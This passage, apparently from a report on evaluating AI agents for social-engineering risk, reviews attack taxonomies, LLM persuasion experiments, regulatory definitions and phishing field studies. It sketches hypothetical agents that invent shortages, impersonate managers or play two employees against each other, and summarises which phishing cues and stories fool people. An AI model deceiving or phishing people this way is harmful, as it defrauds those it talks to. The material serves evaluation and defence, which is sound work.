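The templates, however, should set only the opening situation, because if the designer dictates every step, the test measures whether the agent follows orders. Evaluators can then use the six phases to label what the agent does. They have an advantage over people who study human attackers, because a log of the agent's messages and tool use can show how it gathered information and what it said after the target complied, steps that news reports usually omit.

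### Other ways to divide an attack

Later schemes divide attacks differently, partly because they serve different purposes. *A comprehensive taxonomy of social engineering attacks and defense mechanisms* (Zaoui, Belfaik and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks at three levels, by environment, approach and medium, and adds a separate taxonomy of technical and non-technical defences. This suits an organisation that wants to detect and stop attacks, since its staff can see that a message came by email before they know what the sender wants. But the three levels leave out the attacker's goal and the target, which a test designer has to choose before the test can start.

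*A Taxonomy of Attacks and a Survey of Defence Mechanisms* (Heartfield and Loukas, 2015) is more useful for evaluating AI agents, although it covers only attacks that deceive people through a computer's interface. It classifies each attack using seven questions, three of which Mouton and colleagues' model doesn't include: how automated the attack is, how many steps it needs, and whether the deception continues after it has worked once. The last two would distinguish a single email from a month of chat.

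On the question of automation, Heartfield and Loukas describe a trade-off. An attacker who does everything by hand can adjust the attack along the way, while a fully automatic attack takes less effort but can't be flexible. Most automatic attacks in 2015 used crude deceptions that an experienced user could notice. A conversational agent avoids this trade-off because it can run without supervision, which makes it automatic by their definitions, and still adapt to every answer as a manual attacker can.

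Heartfield and Loukas also classify each component of a complex attack separately. They assume that every component must succeed, so blocking one stops the whole attack. This assumption holds for a fixed chain, such as a spam email that leads to a fake website that installs malware. It may not hold for an agent that can look for another route when one is blocked. If a model fails to get a password by email, the evaluator doesn't know whether the model would have tried by phone.

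*Deepfake Social Engineering*, a scheme for attacks with synthetic media, comes closer to describing an AI agent. Its five dimensions are medium, interactivity, control, familiarity and intended target. Control can lie with a human, software or both. Interactivity ranges from recordings to real-time conversation, a finer division than one-way and two-way. Familiarity is whether the person being imitated is a stranger to the target, an acquaintance or someone close. For agents, it could also cover how well the user knows the agent itself.

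### Fitting the description to an AI agent

Mouton and colleagues designed their model for human attackers, so applying it to AI agents is an extrapolation. Most of its entries are still usable, but several need changes.

| Part of the description | What to do with it in a test of an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Social engineer | Replace with the agent and whoever set its goal |
| Target | Keep, and add the person's circumstances and whether they are the user or a third party |
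| Medium | Keep, but allow more than one |
| Goal | Widen beyond money, access and disruption |
| Tactics | Keep, and record their order |
| Techniques | Keep pretexting and phishing; physical baiting will rarely apply |
| Communication | Keep, and add who started the conversation |
| Phases | Use to label what the agent did, without assuming a fixed order |
| Memory, tools and simultaneous conversations | Add |

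The entry for the attacker needs the most work. A shopping assistant that a company deploys to increase sales might invent a shortage to get a customer to buy. No criminal is involved, and the company may not have wanted its assistant to lie. In other cases the goal could come from the developer's training or from a user who wants help deceiving someone else, or the agent might adopt it while working on another task. The evaluator should record which of these applies, because the remedies differ. A model should refuse a user who asks for help with fraud, but refusal doesn't help if the agent started deceiving people without being asked.

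The goal need not be harmful. An agent that has to get a supplier to reply today has an ordinary business goal, but it could ask honestly or invent an emergency. Wang and colleagues' scheme helps because it allows for sub-goals that do no damage themselves but prepare for something that does, so the record can include an agent's harmless first question.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish a forward strategy, in which the attacker approaches the target, from a reverse one, in which the target comes to the attacker for help. They think the reverse strategy creates more trust. Attackers usually have to arrange it, for instance by causing a network failure and posing as technical support. An AI assistant is in this position by default, since most users start the conversation because they need something. A test in which the agent contacts a stranger would therefore be weak evidence of how persuasive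 the same agent is as a trusted assistant.

Memory changes the order of the phases. In Mouton and colleagues' framework, the attacker gathers information before making contact. An assistant with memory can gather it during weeks of ordinary help, which also builds the relationship, and only later acquire a goal that makes the information useful. The test description should therefore state what the agent already knows about the person, and the evaluator should check whether the agent later uses any of it to pressure them.

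The description should also list the agent's tools, because they determine how well it can support a false claim. An agent with an email account can send a message in a colleague's name, while one without tools can only say that the colleague agrees with it. The agent in AISI's 2026 report similarly used fake identities.

Simultaneous conversations are harder to fit into the model, because it has one target per attack. That target can be an organisation, but the model has no entry for what the agent learns from one person and uses on another. For example, an agent talking to an employee and the employee's manager at the same time could tell each that the other has already approved a payment. Two separate tests with one target each would not give the agent this opportunity.

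### Too many combinations

The obvious objection is that every new entry multiplies the number of possible tests, which was already unmanageable. Wang and colleagues show how fast descriptions multiply. They broke 15 attack scenarios into their parts and linked an attacker to a new victim whenever the attacker's method exploited a weakness that the victim also had. The original scenarios contained 94 paths from an attacker to a victim, and this rule added 251. Wang and colleagues report that the rule found 99.7% of the paths they had labelled, but the labels came from the same set of links. The figure shows that the search worked, but not whether any of the 251 new attacks would succeed against a real person.

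Evaluators can describe a test fully without running every possible combination of entries. The entries also record what the test held fixed. If a developer reports that its model never used false authority, readers need to know whether the test used one-reply emails or long conversations with memory and tools.

The evaluator can also rule out many combinations once they know how people will use the system. A bank's customer-service assistant that can only chat on the bank's website doesn't need to be tested on phone calls or on contacting strangers, unless the bank later gives it those abilities. The evaluator can then group similar situations among the remaining combinations, as Mouton and colleagues did with their ten templates.

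Grouping attack features into templates can make it hard to tell which feature affects the model's behavior. For example, one template might have an agent flatter a stranger by email, while another has it threaten a customer by phone. If the model misbehaves only in the second, the evaluator can't tell whether the medium, the tactic or the target made the difference. To find out whether the medium matters, the evaluator needs at least two tests that differ only in medium.

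## The case for measuring what people do

On the third view, tests should measure how people respond, because whether manipulation works depends on the person targeted. A made-up deadline may panic a new employee and amuse an experienced one. Sorting tests by tactic and describing the whole attack both classify only what the agent does. A pair of tests that differ only in medium, for example, can show whether an agent lies more often by phone than by email, but not whether anyone would believe it. If one agent invents ten deadlines and nobody pays, while another invents one and half its targets pay, the second is more dangerous even though it tried less hard.

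Lists of tactics also come mostly from how humans persuade. If an AI persuades people in some other way, an evaluator using such a list may never test for it. An experiment on people avoids this problem because the evaluator doesn't need to know the method in advance. The evaluator gives the agent a goal, lets it talk to one randomly chosen group and not to another, and compares what the two groups do.

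### What changed people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked about politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The researchers varied the model's instructions at random. In some conversations, the model had to use a strategy from research on persuasion, such as storytelling or moral reframing (fitting an argument to the listener's values). In others, it was told only "Be as persuasive as you can".

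That basic instruction moved people 8.34 points further than the control group. An instruction to provide facts and evidence moved them 10.60 points, more than any other strategy. Moral reframing did worse than the basic instruction. Personalisation, which many people fear most, added only 0.43 points on average. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, less than the 3.5-point difference between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o.

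The models that made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Deception is central to the security taxonomies, but another model did not become significantly more persuasive when the researchers told it to make information up.

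None of Cialdini's six principles covers persuading someone with a large number of factual claims. The nearest match in the security lists is Gragg's "overloading", but it is unclear whether participants had more information than they could process. People may have changed their minds because they learned something, because one claim in thirty happened to suit them, or because they couldn't check the claims fast enough. The first is close to rational persuasion and the last to manipulation.

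A later set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested the importance of volume more directly. The experiments set AI models against 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters and made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction changed length, speed and content together, so it can't show that the number of claims was responsible, but it does show that an evaluator who caps an agent's message length could badly underestimate how persuasive the agent is.

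Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found a similar pattern among voters in a 2025 study in *Nature*. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American part, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. The researchers coded the conversations for 27 rhetorical strategies. Supplying facts was among the best predictors of success, while emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive.

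Coding transcripts can't prove that the facts caused the change, since a model may offer more facts to people who are already listening. The team also stopped the model from citing facts, and Czarnek told Polskie Radio that the effect on Polish voters then fell by 78%.

### Deceiving people who are paid to be right

All these participants were discussing political opinions, on which there is often no right answer. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion in a situation closer to fraud, using a quiz in which wrong answers cost people money. Its first study had 1,242 participants. Quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two options, and earned a reward for correct answers. A persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with them and argued for either the right or the wrong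 answer, which the researchers chose at random. Human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded.

Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a human. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human.

Those last two figures overstate the effect of deception, because people also get answers wrong when no one misleads them. Quiz takers who worked alone got 29.8% of answers wrong, while those who heard Claude argue for the wrong answer got 44.9% wrong, so the deception accounts for about 15 percentage points. The same calculation for human persuaders gives about 8 points. An evaluator without a control group would have attributed all 44.9% to Claude.

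Individuals' rates of compliance with Claude ranged from 10% to 100%. Some of this variation is due to chance, since each person answered only ten questions. But chance alone would produce a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 15 points, and the actual figure was 20. This supports the claim that success depends partly on the person.

Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on. It started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point of compliance per question, while the humans' results barely changed. Quiz takers who stayed confident in the right answer when Claude argued for the wrong one complied less afterwards. An agent that needs only one payment could succeed before its target notices anything, so a score averaged over ten requests may understate the danger of the first request.

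Results for one model may not apply to another. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 showed no significant overall advantage over the earlier human persuaders, though it was better at deception. The reason for Claude's success is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues linked it to words expressing complete certainty, such as "totally", but in the experiments with debaters, AI used fewer such words than people did and still won. Someone who had added "expresses certainty" to a list of tactics after the first study might have misinterpreted the second, but the measured effects would hold under either explanation.

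### From opinions to actions

A person can agree with an argument without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) examined how closely opinions and actions are related by having AI models try to get people in the UK to sign real petitions. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In two studies with 14,779 people, a conversation with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with one on a neutral topic.

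The second study compared eight strategies. Giving information about the issue changed people's opinions the most but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Commitment escalation, which is related to Cialdini's commitment principle, increased signatures by 20.6 points. A combined strategy, which let the model choose among all the others, increased them the most, by 23.7 points.

These results support measuring actions, but they also weaken the evidence from opinion studies, including the finding about facts. Across the eight strategies, the effect on opinions had a correlation of only 0.18 with the effect on signing. Eight strategies are too few to rule out a connection, since a 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. The results for information are stronger evidence, because it had the largest effect on opinions and the smallest effect on signing. An evaluator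 who measured only opinions would have picked it as the most worrying strategy.

All eight strategies worked, and the best was only 7.5 points ahead of the worst. If the same were true of fraud, knowing which tactic an agent used would do little to help predict how many people it would fool. But the researchers expected all eight to work. The people who responded most also already supported the cause, whereas a fraudster usually has to get people to do something they didn't want to do.

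The experiments with debaters ended with a test in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21p per person and the fundraisers by about 7p. The AI again used information, this time about what a donation would achieve. So the kind of information may be what matters when someone has to act, and a single "uses facts" category would not distinguish between kinds.

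### How this differs from obtaining a password or a payment

Most of these studies measured open argument. Participants knew they were in a study, and Nature Asia reported that those in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Liu and colleagues warned quiz takers that their partner's input might not be helpful. Social engineering, however, depends on the target not knowing what the attacker wants. A warning probably makes people more careful, but a paid study also gives them a reason to keep listening, so it is hard to say whether real attacks would work better or worse than the persuasion in these studies.

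The agent in most of these experiments didn't need a pretext either. A voter can judge an argument for a candidate without knowing who wrote it. An employee who receives a request for a password has to decide whether the sender is from the IT department, however many accurate facts about password security the message contains. For the same reason, the small effect of personalisation may not carry over to social engineering. The models in the 2025 experiments were given information such as the participant's age, politics and initial opinion. Someone impersonating a manager would want the manager's name and current project, to make the false identity believable.

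Opinion scores and fraud rates also mean different things. A 2-point average shift in opinion could come from everyone moving slightly, and it might not change anyone's vote. If 2% of employees reveal a password when asked, an attacker who contacts 100 of them has an 87% chance of getting at least one password (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, if their decisions are independent), which may be enough to get into the network.

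Influence on what people do also doesn't have to last as long to cause harm as influence on what they think. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is reassuring about a brief political conversation, but a victim who regrets a bank transfer the next morning may already have lost the money.

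### How rules and developers define the risk

Current rules and company policies mostly define manipulation by its consequences, though some also name broad kinds of method. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the most demanding. Its first prohibition applies only if several conditions are all met, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. The AI system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that aim to materially distort someone's behaviour or have that effect, and the result must be significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the EU added new prohibitions to Article 5 in July 2026 but left this wording unchanged.

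The harm test excludes much deceptive conduct. A shopping assistant that invents a shortage to sell a cheap umbrella uses a deceptive technique but probably doesn't cause significant harm, whereas an agent that uses the same lie to empty someone's savings account probably does. Because likely harm is enough, a regulator can act before anyone is harmed, and the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

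The Act also requires that the person made a decision "they would not have otherwise taken". This is a causal claim, and an experiment with a control group is a good way to test it, because a transcript full of manipulative cues can't show what the person would have done without them.

The EU has a separate, voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI models. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. It defines the risk as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A single fraud against a junior employee would not obviously meet this definition, but an agent that could repeat it thousands of times might. The code also lists both the ability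 to manipulate and the tendency to do so as sources of risk, so a developer has reason to measure each.

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework's critical capability levels, the points at which it thinks a model could become severely dangerous. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025), but it does not specify tactics. In March 2026, Google DeepMind called the level exploratory and said that measuring both efficacy and propensity, as in its study of 10,101 people, would help it design better safeguards. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still lists harmful manipulation under misuse, so an agent that manipulated people without being asked would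 fit the category poorly.

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would address persuasion through rules for its models, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Those measures may stop some attackers, but they don't set a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI must add safeguards.

| Rule or policy | Methods | Outcomes |
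|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | A distorted decision and actual or likely significant harm |
| EU code of practice | Persuasion, deception and personalised targeting | Distorted beliefs or behaviour among many people or high-stakes decision-makers |
| Google DeepMind's capability level | No specific tactics | Substantial, systematic changes in beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts |
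| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Persuasion no longer tracked | No threshold for persuasion |

None of these definitions mentions authority, urgency or reciprocity. A developer could test every tactic on Cialdini's list and still not know whether its model exceeds DeepMind's threshold or causes significant harm. But measuring outcomes alone would not be enough to show a breach of Article 5, because a breach also requires a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.

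### The limits of experiments on people

Researchers are not allowed to cause the outcomes that would matter most. No ethics committee would let an AI take participants' savings, so experimenters use petitions, quiz earnings and a £1 bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the actions in the petition studies required little of people. Someone who gives away 21p of a bonus they just received might be far more careful with £2,000 of their own. Researchers could get somewhat closer by giving participants a secret code worth part of their payment and having the agent try to obtain it. This would measure whether people hand over something they have a reason to protect. It still wouldn't reproduce the fear of losing a job, which an attacker posing as a manager can exploit.

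People who volunteer for studies may also differ from the most likely victims. Researchers have good reasons not to recruit, say, recently bereaved people for an experiment on emotional pressure. Average effects can also hide a small group in serious danger.

Human studies are also slow. The 2025 experiments on political persuasion ran from December 2024 to May 2025, and developers can release several models in five months. Researchers can't assume that results from old models hold for new ones, as the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o shows.

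The number of participants needed grows quickly as an evaluator compares more tactics. Suppose 10% of people comply with one agent and 15% with another. A study needs about 680 people per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing eight tactics with a control group would take nine groups of this size, or about 6,100 people, for one model in one situation. An evaluator can label 6,100 transcripts for much less money, so the first two views remain attractive even to people who agree that outcomes matter most.

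Another objection is that manipulation may be morally wrong even when it fails, and an experiment that records only what people did afterwards does not measure this process harm. If an agent poses as a bank official and the customer hangs up, the agent has still lied to the customer.

An agent's failure to deceive anyone in a small study is weak evidence that it is safe. If it tries to deceive 100 participants and none of them complies, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 30,000 victims over a million conversations. A developer who read the transcripts would see attempted deception in all 100 cases and know that something was wrong.

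Outcomes also don't separate manipulation from good advice. When Claude argued for the right answers in Liu and colleagues' quiz, accuracy rose from 70% to 82%, and the overall compliance rate includes both this help and the deception. In the donation experiment, the AI's 21p would be the same whether its statements about the charity were true or invented. To know which, an evaluator would have to read the conversations and check the claims.

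## Whether the tactic decides if people fall for phishing

An evaluator who sorts tests by tactic assumes that the tactic strongly affects whether people comply. Security researchers have tested this in field experiments by sending harmless phishing emails to students or employees who didn't know about the test. These experiments are closer to real fraud than most experiments on AI persuasion, in which participants knew that someone might try to influence them. But people wrote the emails, so the results may not apply to AI-written phishing.

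### The average and the spread

*A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility* (Sommestad and Karlzén) covers 48 papers that met its criteria in a March 2019 literature search. These papers contained 145 measurements of the susceptibility rate, the share of recipients who comply with a fraudulent message. The average rate was 21% (95% confidence interval 19% to 24%).

That narrow interval is for the 21% average and doesn't predict how any particular email will do. Sommestad and Karlzén calculated that 99.2% of the variation between results (a statistic called I²) came from real differences in the emails, the recipients or the way researchers ran the experiments, rather than from chance. The median experiment had 248 recipients, and with that many, chance would rarely move the observed rate more than about 5 points from a true rate of 21%. The averages for different kinds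 of experiment ranged from 4% to 68%.

Grouping the experiments by a single feature can be misleading, because they differ in many other ways. Across the experiments, emails from supposed strangers fooled an average of 36% of recipients, while emails from senders the recipient had reason to trust fooled 20%. But when Jagatic and colleagues tested both kinds of sender in one experiment, emails that seemed to come from someone the recipient knew fooled 72% of people, and emails from a stranger fooled 16%. The experiments with strangers may have used more tempting stories or less wary recipients.

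### Comparing two versions of an email

Comparisons within one experiment avoid much of this problem. Researchers usually report them as a relative risk, which is the susceptibility rate under one condition divided by the rate under another. For the known sender, the relative risk is 72 ÷ 16 = 4.5. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 means the condition protects people.

Sommestad and Karlzén calculated average relative risks for several conditions:

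| Condition | Relative risk | 95% interval | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful story | 5.9 | 4.3–7.9 | 39 |
| Established deceptive tactic | 2.6 | 1.8–3.7 | 8 |
| Message adapted to the recipient | 1.5 | 1.1–2.0 | 13 |
| Recipient had phishing training | 0.4 | 0.1–1.3 | 11 |

If a plain email fools 5% of people, a relative risk of 2.6 means adding a tactic would raise this to 13%. This large effect supports sorting tests by tactic. But only two of the studies were designed to test such tactics, and an average over eight comparisons can include tactics that made no difference or fooled fewer people.

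The figure for the story is inflated, which partly explains why it is even larger. Nobody decided in advance which story should do better, and Sommestad and Karlzén always divided the higher click rate by the lower, so the ratio could never fall below 1. If one story gets twice as many clicks as another in one company and half as many in a second, neither is better overall, but this method would record a relative risk of 2 both times. Chance inflates the ratio further. If two equally good emails each go to 100 people and 10% click on average, the luckier email will typically get nearly 12 clicks and the other just over 8, a ratio of about 1.4.

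We therefore can't conclude from the 5.9 and the 2.6 that the story matters more than twice as much as the tactic. If Sommestad and Karlzén had ordered the tactics the same way, a tactic that drove people away would have counted as a success for the version without it.

Still, some differences between stories are far too large to be due to chance. Goel and colleagues sent 7,225 undergraduates imitation phishing emails in eight versions. A credit card scam fooled 0.3% of the students who received it, while a warning about their course registration fooled 37%. The registration story was relevant to nearly every student, but it also threatened them with a loss, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the story.

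### Experiments that varied the tactic

To isolate a tactic's effect, researchers have to change the tactic and keep the rest of the message the same. *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks* (Wright, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) did this with 2,624 students at a university in the American Midwest, according to a review of earlier research in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026). Each student received one of 64 versions of an email asking them to enter their login details on a fake university website. The versions covered every combination of Cialdini's six principles, with each principle either included or left out (2⁶). If the groups were equal in size, each tactic appeared in the emails of about 1,312 students, half the total.

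Liking, scarcity, social proof and reciprocity all made students more likely to enter their details, and liking had the largest effect. Consistency made no difference, and authority made students less likely to comply. The gaps between the successful tactics could be small, with susceptibility rates of 10.3% for liking and 9.1% for scarcity.

Wright and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much choice the recipient seemed to have. People were more vulnerable to tactics that let them feel they were acting freely, which an order from an authority doesn't do, and less vulnerable to tactics that relied on an invented shared past, such as a promise they had never made. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment used a single basic message at one university, and a student may have less to fear from ignoring an official email than an employee who could lose a job.

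*The persuasion and security awareness experiment* tested authority face to face. Thirty-one people playing the attacker visited 118 employees in their offices and followed a script to ask for their office keys. Half of the visitors used authority. The researchers had also taught a random half of the employees about social engineering and how to counter it. Authority had no significant effect on whether employees gave up their keys. Of the employees without the training, 62.5% gave them up, compared with 37.0% of those with it.

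This is weaker evidence against authority having an effect than it may appear. If about half the employees met a visitor who used authority, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 26 percentage points, roughly the size of the training effect. It could easily have missed a difference of 10 points, which would matter a lot to an employer.

A third experiment found that the most effective tactic depends on the recipient's age. In *Age-Related Vulnerabilities to Social-Engineering Attacks*, Oliveira, Rocha and colleagues sent a spear-phishing email every day for 21 days to 100 adults aged 18 to 37 and 58 adults aged 62 to 89. A browser plug-in recorded which web addresses they visited. The researchers balanced the emails by tactic and area of life, so that no tactic was tied to a single topic. According to *Lumen* (2021), a paper on detecting influence in text, the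 team found that young adults were most vulnerable to scarcity and older adults to reciprocity, while authority was highly effective with both groups. An evaluator who tested scarcity only on older people would underestimate its effect.

Lawall also found authority effective, but with a different kind of study. In a regression on 300 phishing samples from ten types of attack, liking and authority were the best predictors of success. The study measured success for each sample and did not randomly assign recipients to different versions of a message. If skilled attackers tend to choose authority and also write better emails, authority will predict success even if it contributes nothing to it.

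### Authority and urgency in the workplace

Workplace studies have reached opposite conclusions about authority and urgency. Hydari and colleagues summarise a 2018 study in which Williams and colleagues analysed nine simulated phishing emails that a large UK public organisation had sent to about 62,000 employees. Both tactics increased clicks, and authority had the stronger effect.

With 62,000 employees, the study measured each email's click rate precisely, but it tested only nine emails. If five of them used authority, and four of those each fooled 5% of people while the fifth had an unusually convincing story and fooled 40%, the average for authority would be 12%. If the four emails without authority also each fooled 5%, authority would appear to more than double the risk, but the whole difference would come from one email. The study would need more emails to reduce this problem, because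 another 60,000 employees would only make each email's click rate more precise.

In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues sent more than 13,000 messages, drawn from 31 basic emails, to about 1,300 employees of 20 European companies with the same owner over 12 months. Recipients did something unsafe, such as clicking a link or entering data, in 5.1% of cases. Neither authority nor urgency had any meaningful relationship with unsafe actions. Appeals to altruism had the strongest correlation (0.070), followed by an apparently internal sender (0.060) and personalisation (0.046).

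Tóth and colleagues call these effects modest, but correlations are bound to look small when few people click. If half of the messages had appealed to altruism, a correlation of 0.070 would mean that about 6.6% of them succeeded, compared with 3.6% of the rest, a relative risk of almost 1.9. The study is therefore consistent with some tactics mattering considerably, though not the two that security training usually warns about.

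Success rates varied much more between individual emails than between tactics. A personalised notification that a colleague had mentioned the recipient in Jira, a program for tracking work, fooled 36% of recipients, the most of any email. A fake delivery notice from DHL fooled nobody. It went to only one of 30 groups, or roughly 43 people, so its true rate could be as high as 7%, still far below 36%. Tóth and colleagues classed both emails as authoritative and neither as urgent. They classed about three-quarters of the 31 emails as authoritative, which suggests that the category was too broad to distinguish a routine system notice from a manager's order.

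Tóth and colleagues suggest that employees have grown used to urgent and authoritative messages. Training during the study doesn't seem to be the reason, because every cue they tested became less successful at a similar rate over the year. Employees may already have been wary of these tactics before the study began.

Urgency can also come from the recipient's job. Hydari and colleagues describe a 2023 field study of 133 university finance employees in which those in workgroups under greater time pressure were more susceptible to phishing. A test that records only the deadline in the agent's message would miss that pressure.

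The evidence on these two tactics is therefore inconsistent:

| Study | What the researchers studied | Authority | Urgency or scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | 2,624 students | Reduced compliance | Increased compliance |
| *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* | 118 employees | No significant effect | Not tested |
| Oliveira and colleagues | 158 adults | Effective at all ages | Most effective with young adults |
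| Williams and colleagues | Nine emails, about 62,000 employees | Increased clicks | Increased clicks |
| Lawall | 300 phishing samples | Predicted success | Did not predict success |
| Tóth and colleagues | 31 emails, about 1,300 employees | No relationship | No relationship |

### How well the message fits the recipient's work

In several years of phishing exercises with their own staff, researchers at NIST found that people concentrated on an email's convincing details and discounted the suspicious ones when it fitted their work, but noticed what was wrong with it when it didn't. An unpaid invoice, for example, looks ordinary to someone who pays invoices but strange to a chemist.

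*A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019) built this observation into a method for rating how hard a phishing email is to detect, now known as the NIST Phish Scale. The rater first counts the cues that could give the email away, such as spelling mistakes, a strange address or a generic greeting. One to eight cues count as few, 9 to 14 as some, and 15 or more as many. The rater then judges whether the email's premise has a high, medium or low fit with the recipients' work and expectations. A table combines the two ratings into a level of difficulty. For example, an email with few cues and a high fit is very difficult to detect, while one with many cues and a low fit is among the least difficult. Fit counts for more than cues, so an email with many cues is still moderately difficult to detect if the fit is high.

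The scale treats tactics in almost the opposite way from Cialdini. It lists urgency, threats and posing as an authority figure as cues, and counts each instance as making the email easier to detect. Steves and colleagues acknowledge that the same cue can convince one person and alert another.

Steves and colleagues applied the scale to seven exercises. The three emails with a high fit had click rates of 20.5%, 43.8% and 49.3%. The three with a medium fit had rates between 8.7% and 11.6%, and the one with a low fit had a rate of 11.0%. High fit went with more clicks, but there was no sign that medium fit drew more clicks than low fit. Five of the exercises, including all three with a high fit, involved only 64 to 73 people in a single department. They also used the click rates to set the boundaries between few, some and many cues, so these seven exercises can't independently confirm that the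 scale works. NIST published a user guide for the scale in 2023.

The ratings don't fully separate fit from tactic either. One of the two most successful emails appeared to come from NIST's director and announced a new safety requirement. Steves and colleagues rated its fit as high partly because safety was important to the organisation and partly because the director was an authority figure. The other email warned of possible disciplinary action over visits to restricted websites and told staff to log in immediately. Steves and colleagues rated its fit higher partly because the threat was serious. Both emails could therefore be used as evidence for the effect of authority and urgency or for the effect of fit.

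### Why the same tactic succeeds and fails

Some researchers may have used the tactics badly. Sommestad and Karlzén raise this possibility for authority, reasoning that because real attackers rely on it heavily, either the attackers are making a mistake or researchers haven't imitated them well. Different studies count an official-looking logo, a named director or a threat of punishment as authority, and there is no reason to expect these to work equally well. Poor execution could explain why authority failed in a particular experiment, but it is harder to test as a general explanation because supporters of any tactic can blame the wording whenever the tactic fails. Researchers would need several writers to produce their own version of each tactic, so that one clumsy email couldn't determine the result.

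Technical problems can look like poor execution. If 10% of people who see an urgent email click on it, but a spam filter blocks 40% of the emails, researchers will record a rate of 6% and may conclude that urgency puts people off. Only 10 of the 48 papers in the meta-analysis clearly reported checking whether their emails arrived.

Confounding between the tactic and the story better explains much of the workplace evidence. When each email has its own premise, sender and wording, researchers can't tell whether these or the tactic produced the clicks. This problem affects Williams and colleagues' nine emails and, to a lesser extent, Tóth and colleagues' 31. It can't explain Wright and colleagues' results, because they added tactics to the same basic message. But a tactic that fails in a message about a university website might succeed in one about an unpaid bill, so results from a single story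 may not apply to others. *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (2019) cites a similar interaction from security training, where facts and advice worked better coming from an expert, and personal stories worked better coming from someone similar to the reader.

A tactic's effect also depends on the recipient. In Oliveira and colleagues' experiment, the most effective tactic varied with age. Appeals to authority or scarcity can also make some people suspicious. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on phishing susceptibility, describes a study in which people were more likely to classify an email as phishing when it used either tactic.

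Hydari and colleagues provide the best evidence that individuals are especially susceptible to particular tactics. They analysed 17 phishing campaigns that a university ran on 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020, and coded each email for five cues: authority, urgency, a financial appeal, curiosity and internal context. They measured the similarity of two emails by dividing the number of cues they shared by the number of distinct cues found in either. For example, if one email uses authority and urgency and another uses authority and curiosity, they share one of three cues, so their similarity is 0.33.

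Staff who clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for staff who hadn't clicked. Much of this gap exists because some people are more likely than others to click on any email. After adjusting for this, Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 4.1 percentage points if the two emails shared no cues and by 11.1 points if their cues were identical. They say these estimates may be upper limits, because the adjustment may not have removed all lasting differences between people.

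This result is a reason for evaluators to keep tactics in their tests, since a person who resists one cue may fall for another. But it doesn't isolate the effect of tactics. Five of the 17 emails combined a financial appeal with curiosity, and all five were also formatted as routine transactions with a button to press. People who clicked on several of them may have been responding to that format.

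Story and recipient together explain the conflicting results better than poor execution does, because they also account for the differences between emails that use the same tactic. The tactic still affects whether people fall for phishing. In Wright and colleagues' experiment, which kept the story fixed and randomly assigned recipients to versions, four of the six tactics increased compliance. But a tactic's effect changes with the story and the recipient, and it is uncertain whether authority increases or decreases compliance.

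### The consequences for tests sorted by tactic

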